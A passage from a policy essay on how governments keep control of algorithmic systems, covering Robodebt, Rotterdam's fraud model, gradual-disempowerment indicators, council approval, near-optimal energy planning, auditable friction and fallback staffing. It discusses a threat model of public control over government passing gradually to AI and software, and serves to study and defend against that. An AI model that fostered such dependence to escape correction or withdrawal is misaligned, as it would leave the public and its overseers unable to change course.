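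Stopping the scheme did not undo its effects. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A further settlement in June 2026 brought the cost to the government to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is well above the total debts the scheme had raised.

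### Rotterdam's fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built by the consultancy Accenture, to score the fraud risk of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Officials considered the scores when they chose whom to investigate. In some investigations, they only checked documents such as bank statements. In others, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, they visited people's homes and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large demands for repayment.

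A case like Amato's would have been very difficult in Rotterdam, because recipients couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them. External auditors backed by the government pointed this out, and also warned that some of the data could bias the results. The city paused the model in 2021 after their findings, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund recounts in its copy of an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED. (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the model in 2023 because of the journalists' work. The pause may have become permanent then, but it came first.)

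The auditors succeeded because they could examine the whole system without waiting for a complaint. The city also had an acceptable fallback, since it could select people for investigation by another method while everyone's benefits continued.

Rotterdam stopped using the model without knowing how unfair it was. According to Lighthouse Reports in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city told the newsroom that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later reconstructed the model and found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The journalists had made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, but they were also lucky. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam's officials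 sent them key information by accident.

Withdrawing a system doesn't always end the practice behind it. The Netherlands phased out another fraud scorecard nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using separate software with the same scoring method.

### What would show a wider loss

Robodebt, Rotterdam and Poland's decision to drop its profiling of the unemployed show that courts, auditors and governments could still regain control of a system that had been running for years. They are evidence against any claim that control is already lost everywhere, but much weaker evidence about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and neither it nor Rotterdam's system replaced much of the work that a state needs from its people. Governments used both to look for fraud or overpayments,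 which they can stop doing for a year without much harm to the public. Stopping the software that pays benefits would be far harder. The cases are also well known partly because somebody stopped the systems, so they can't show how many others are still running.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching the complexity of legislation, AI's role in policy, courts and security forces, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. Sahoo suggests watching the gap in speed between human and machine decisions, how long policy experts stay in their jobs, and how often people challenge a recommendation. Most of these indicators are ambiguous, as override rates are. American welfare rules were too long for staff to apply in full well before AI, and people may challenge recommendations less often because the software has improved.

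Failed attempts to change course would be stronger evidence. Suppose a government wins an election on a promise to change how the state allocates housing, has the legal power to do it, and gives up because housing services cannot run without the existing software. One such failure might only be the result of bad planning. If the same thing happened in housing, tax and health at once, and a later government failed again after years of preparation, the public would have lost control of more than a single system.

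A government could also look for this trend early by regularly testing how much of each essential service its staff could run without the software, or with a replacement from another supplier. If benefits, tax and hospital staff could handle 60% of their work in 2027, 30% in 2030 and 5% in 2033, the fallback would be disappearing across the state. Researchers could check whether a change of government still altered spending and services as much as it used to. They would need figures from before the software arrived, because debts, treaties and courts have always limited what a new government can do.

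Showing that the loss was permanent would be harder still. A minister who can't withdraw a system this year may have a successor who can, once the agency has trained new staff. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires separate evidence that authority has moved to AI, that people have less influence as a result, and that they have no realistic way to get it back.

Existing evidence falls far short of showing that control has been lost across a whole government. The studies of overrides in Sweden, Kentucky and elsewhere concern control over individual cases, and Robodebt and Rotterdam concern control over single systems. Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with history and analogy, and report no results for the indicators they propose. Sahoo's figures on lost capacity come from a simulation in which capacity can't recover. None of this work compares, between two dates, how well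 a whole government could manage without its software. Without that comparison, nobody can show that the public is losing control of government as a whole, or that a government's control is secure.

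## Giving people a say over objectives, options and withdrawal

An official's choice can narrow long before a case reaches her, and a minister's power to withdraw software can become useless years after the agency bought it. Improving how officials sign off on decisions is therefore not enough. Reformers have also proposed changes to how agencies adopt systems, how software presents options, and how governments keep the ability to stop using it. Governments have tried some of these changes, but many remain proposals.

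### Approval before use

Green, who argued that human oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, would require agencies to get approval before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software, as several American jurisdictions have decided about police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would weigh how much discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the software is, given the stakes.

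If a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the agency can mostly automate it, as the Dutch did with student grants. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should still decide, and the agency may add software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Green wants agencies to test people and software together, first in quick experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. When Green wrote in 2022, no policy required this before a launch. The Colorado child-protection trial shows how much such a test can reveal, but it ran for 17 months, and a small council couldn't do that for every product it buys. Laboratory experiments are cheaper, though people may behave differently with real cases and a manager watching. Testing before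 launch also delays the benefits if the software turns out to help.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted a similar procedure for surveillance technology in 2018. City departments must publish a report on a tool's proposed uses, effects and governance, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Governments already use both kinds of review, but Green's full process, which makes evidence about human oversight a condition of approval, is still a proposal.

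Councillors can rubber-stamp decisions too. A councillor who receives a 200-page report and a vendor's reassurance is in much the same position as the housing official with her fluent draft letter. It might help if the report showed consequences as well as weights. Few councillors could say whether travel time deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but most would have a view if they saw which clinics would close under each.

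Approval before adoption has a big advantage over any later veto. If the council says no, the department carries on as before, with its staff and routines intact. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, that kind of fallback lets a voter refuse a bad proposal.

### Limits on what a system may optimise

Santoro proposes four kinds of limit. The first restricts the objective. For example, a city might let software pursue efficiency only if no neighbourhood systematically loses out. The second and third specify which data the system may use and when it must hand a decision to a person. The fourth sets out when the agency must review or suspend the system, with an automatic pause if its results leave the expected range.

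Legislatures would set the basic limits, and agencies would adapt them to each use. Vendors would have to show how their products implement those limits before winning a contract. The timing makes sense because a city has the most bargaining power before it depends on the product. But Santoro gives no example of a city that has bought software this way.

Someone also has to turn each limit into a number. Suppose a city requires an average ambulance response time of at most 12 minutes in every district. A district where nine calls take 10 minutes each and the tenth takes 30 meets this limit. The software may leave the worst-served district at exactly 12 minutes, just as the council's plan gave programmes B and C only their minimums.

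General rules can't allow for every case either. If a bridge closes in June, weights that the council approved in January may leave a village without cover. Santoro's rule about unexpected results would help only if the software detected something odd, and software with an out-of-date map might produce a rota that looks normal. Somebody therefore needs the power to make exceptions, as the British law on fettering already requires where an official has discretion. The agency should also record the exceptions, because twenty that depart from the rule in the same way are a good reason to change it.

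### Several good plans instead of one

Green's scheme fits predictions about individuals better than plans. Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction problems, but not decisions that balance a prediction against other aims. Nearly every public plan balances aims, so the scheme would make planning by hand the default. Yet an ambulance director needs software even to find out what moving one ambulance would do. A sensible compromise is for software to work out which plans are possible and what they cost, and for people to choose among plans that differ in kind.

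Energy planners have a method for this, known as modelling to generate alternatives, which *G-ORACLE* (2026) describes as widely used in their field. The software first finds the cheapest plan, which costs $f^*$. The planners then choose a margin $\epsilon$ and turn cost from the objective into a constraint:

$$f(x)\le(1+\epsilon)f^*.$$

Any plan $x$ that satisfies this costs at most slightly more than the cheapest plan. The software then searches these plans with one new objective at a time, such as building as few onshore wind turbines as possible, as many as possible, or as little solar power as possible. Each search returns an extreme plan that meets electricity demand and stays within the cost margin.

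Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied the method to Europe's electricity supply. Their model divides the continent into 100 regions and a year into two-hour steps. They minimised and maximised each of eight groups of equipment at eight margins and three climate targets, which gave $2\times8\times8\times3=384$ plans. The cheapest plan for a fully renewable system cost €246 billion a year and got more than half its electricity from offshore wind, but the alternatives were very different.

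| Extra cost accepted | What becomes possible in a fully renewable system |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (about €1.2 billion a year) | Onshore wind capacity can vary by about 200 gigawatts in either direction |
| 1% (€2.5 billion) | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% (€10 billion) | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% (€18 billion) | No offshore wind |
| 10% (€25 billion) | No solar |

A government could avoid all the onshore turbines in the cheapest plan by spending 4% more, but it might not realise this if it saw only that plan. The searches also show that Europe can't drop both onshore and offshore wind and stay within 10% of the lowest cost, and that it needs some hydrogen storage and new transmission capacity in every case. A minister who has promised voters no turbines and no new power lines would learn about these limits before approving a plan.

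Neumann and Brown also found that, with a 95% cut in emissions, any one country could do without any one generation or storage technology and Europe's total cost would rise by no more than 5%. That is still up to €10 billion a year, and the country's neighbours would have to build more to compensate.

Neumann and Brown acknowledge that their results rest on a single set of cost assumptions and leave out heating and transport. If solar panels turn out much cheaper than assumed, the best plan and those close to it in cost will change. But nobody can forecast the cost of a continent's power system to within 0.5%, so a difference that small is a poor reason to reject a plan people prefer.

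The near-optimal set gives the minister more choice here, because planners would otherwise have shown the minister only one plan. The same kind of set restricted the council's finance director because her council forbade everything outside it.

### When residents choose

Researchers seldom show the alternatives to the people who would live with them. For *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025), Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues did so in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard that has closed its coal power plant and now relies on diesel. They started from a model that the community council had helped commission for its energy plan, and calculated 56,050 workable designs. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set spending on wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The sliders allowed only workable combinations,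 and the screen showed the effect on prices, emissions and other measures.

In sessions of only 5 to 20 minutes, residents who said they cared about a particular measure generally found designs that did better on it, except when that measure was the price of heat. By that standard they had real influence over the design, but this was a research exercise and the designs didn't bind the council.

The median design they chose also cost 91% more than the cheapest, though when the researchers asked directly how much extra would be acceptable, the median answer was 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest showing the cost as a household bill. They also note that the Norwegian government heavily subsidises the town, so some residents may reasonably have expected somebody else to pay.

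Some residents wanted options that the sliders left out. The researchers excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because even a small reactor would be too big for the town. Both reasons, one political and one technical, are open to argument. Other residents suggested using less energy, but there was no slider for that. The researchers' judgement also shaped the measures on the screen. Their score for how vulnerable a system was gave half its weight to imported energy and a fifth to dependence on the weather, so it didn't reflect the concerns of a resident who worried more about a winter with little wind or sun than about a delayed energy shipment.

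### Who picks the options

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) is planning where Great Britain should build electricity and hydrogen infrastructure from 2030 to 2050. NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs* explain that NESO uses an economic model to find a least-cost system that meets demand, climate and security requirements, with cost forecasts and build rates from the energy ministry. NESO was due to give the Energy Secretary six possible pathways in a confidential report in summer 2026. The Energy Secretary selects one, and the public can then comment on it in a consultation planned for early 2027.

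A choice of six options is an improvement on a single plan to accept or reject. NESO also surveyed more than 9,000 people, and its consultation on the method drew over 900 comments, according to the Renewables Grid Initiative. People could comment on the method and will be able to comment on the draft plan, but they have no say in the choice between the six. Regen, a membership organisation that works on clean energy, objects in *Optimising for fairness* (2026) that developing and presenting the options is arguably the key decision. It asked NESO to show the six to its existing working groups first, with an analysis of which communities would host the infrastructure. Regen also found it unclear how NESO weighs social and environmental factors against each other.

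NESO responds that the British, Scottish and Welsh governments set the process and that only they can change it. Secrecy may also be defensible, because publishing six maps could unsettle people in places that only one pathway would affect. But while the report stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the pathways differ substantially or are six versions of the same plan. A narrow selection may be little help to the person who has to approve one, as Ali and colleagues found with menus of policies.

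One remedy would be to let people other than the planners choose what the software searches for. In Neumann and Brown's method, running another search only requires changing the objective, and each search took about six and a half hours of computing on average. A regional government could ask for the plan with the fewest pylons in its area, and an opposition party could ask for the one with the least nuclear power. This would spread the power to set the agenda, but the planners would keep some of it because they would still choose the technologies, the cost figures and the margin.

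*Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) warns that a handful of alternatives may leave out important ones, and maps the whole near-optimal set instead. But a minister can't read thousands of designs, so somebody would have to summarise them or build sliders for exploring them.

### Friction at the point of decision

Having more plans to choose from doesn't help the housing official whose software hid a phone note. Niu proposes four remedies for decisions like hers and calls the extra work they create "auditable friction".

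The cheapest safeguard is a record of what the software left out. Each draft would come with a list of the documents it used, those it found but dropped, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each. The official might not read the list, but an auditor could compare thousands of them. If the software dropped 60% of phone notes but only 20% of letters, the auditor would see a pattern not visible in any single file. However, the list can't include documents that the search never found.

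Niu would also slow down high-stakes approvals. Before a decision took effect, the official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the sources or write down her reasons. If this takes five minutes per decision, it adds about 83 hours per 1,000 decisions, or about four hours if the agency requires it only for the 50 most serious. Niu doubts that private firms would accept such delays under competition, and would rely on public procurement and regulation to impose them.

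The agency has to be careful about which decisions it slows. Green reports that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its child-welfare tool. Staff who agree with the tool need neither, so the rule adds to the burden McLaughlin and Spiess described of departing from a recommendation. Asking for reasons whether staff agree or override would remove much of that difference. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, add that officials should give the reasons in their own words. For 1,000 decisions, full explanations at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, and single sentences at one minute each would take 17. A language model can also write the sentence, so supervisors would have to discuss some of the cases with the official in person.

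Delays also affect people waiting for money. An agency could spare them by slowing only refusals and demands for repayment. But if refusing takes longer than granting, busy officials will probably refuse less often. If a legislature wants that, it should say so openly rather than leave the decision to whoever designs the form.

Niu's third remedy is a safety team that can block a system's release and doesn't answer to the people trying to improve the system's scores. As proof of the team's independence, Niu wants to see releases it has delayed or stopped. That is reasonable evidence, but a team may never block anything because the systems it reviews are good, and a team that has to prove its independence may start blocking harmless ones.

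The fourth is a compulsory counter-case. Along with the letter demanding £6,000, the official would get the best argument that the tenant owes nothing, and would record why she chose one over the other. Preparing the counter-case could have turned up the phone note, because software searching for evidence in the tenant's favour will use different search terms. It would have achieved little if the software had worked from the same eight documents.

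Niu doesn't test any of these remedies, and Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective with no new data. The closest evidence comes from experiments, such as one in which physicians did better with warnings about particular recommendations, and from work Green cites on making people judge a case before they see the software's advice. Neither shows how a year of compulsory steps that slow decisions would affect a busy benefits office.

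### Expiry dates, spare staff and rehearsals

Governments already put time limits on some optimised plans. The American organ network's emergency change to its lung scores has an expiry date, and NESO will update its energy plan every three years. NESO accepts that regular updates have a drawback, because investors want continuity. A review can also come too late. The energy plan will include a range of capacities for each area but a single figure for network planners to build to, and a new government can't easily move a power line once it is built.

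An expiry date means that a system's supporters must win a new vote to keep it, rather than its critics having to win one to stop it. But it can backfire for the reason Romer and Rosenthal gave against zero-base budgeting. If the software that pays benefits loses its authorisation on 31 March and nothing can replace it, legislators will renew it on almost any terms. Santoro's automatic pause has the same weakness. A law that sets an expiry date should therefore also specify what happens if the authorisation lapses, and the agency must be able to carry that out.

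How many staff that takes depends on how quickly the agency needs to recover. Take the benefits agency that once had 400 caseworkers and could triple a smaller staff each year by training recruits. To get back to 400 within $n$ years, it must keep at least

$$\frac{400}{3^n}.$$

That means 134 caseworkers to recover in one year, 45 to recover in two or 15 to recover in three. If the agency can keep the software running in the meantime, 45 may well be enough. They should spend their time deciding real claims, picked at random, without the software. At 500 claims each per year, they would decide 22,500, about 11% of the total. The agency could also use their decisions as an independent check on the software's errors.

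If the software had to stop overnight, those 45 would be far too few. The agency would need a simple rule for everyone else, such as continuing each person's last payment while staff deal with new and urgent claims. This would overpay some people for a while, and the agency would have to decide in advance whether to ask for the money back.

Rehearsals would show whether any of this works. An office that handles 5% of claims needs 20 caseworkers to run without the software, so an agency with 45 could try this for a week without creating a backlog. The agency would find out whether staff can still open the old files, and whether the housing authority and the schools can cope when the automatic updates stop. Some claimants might get slower or worse decisions that week, so the agency should hold the first rehearsal in a quiet period and protect urgent payments.

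The case for spare staff and rehearsals rests less on any trial than on this sort of arithmetic and on experience with Robodebt, where the department could still work out debts from people's real earnings. Salaries for 45 caseworkers are also tempting to cut in every budget, because the software could do their work in a normal year. But the caseworkers would help the minister even if she never switched the software off. A supplier that has seen an office manage for a week without its product has less reason to think she is bluffing when she refuses to pay double.
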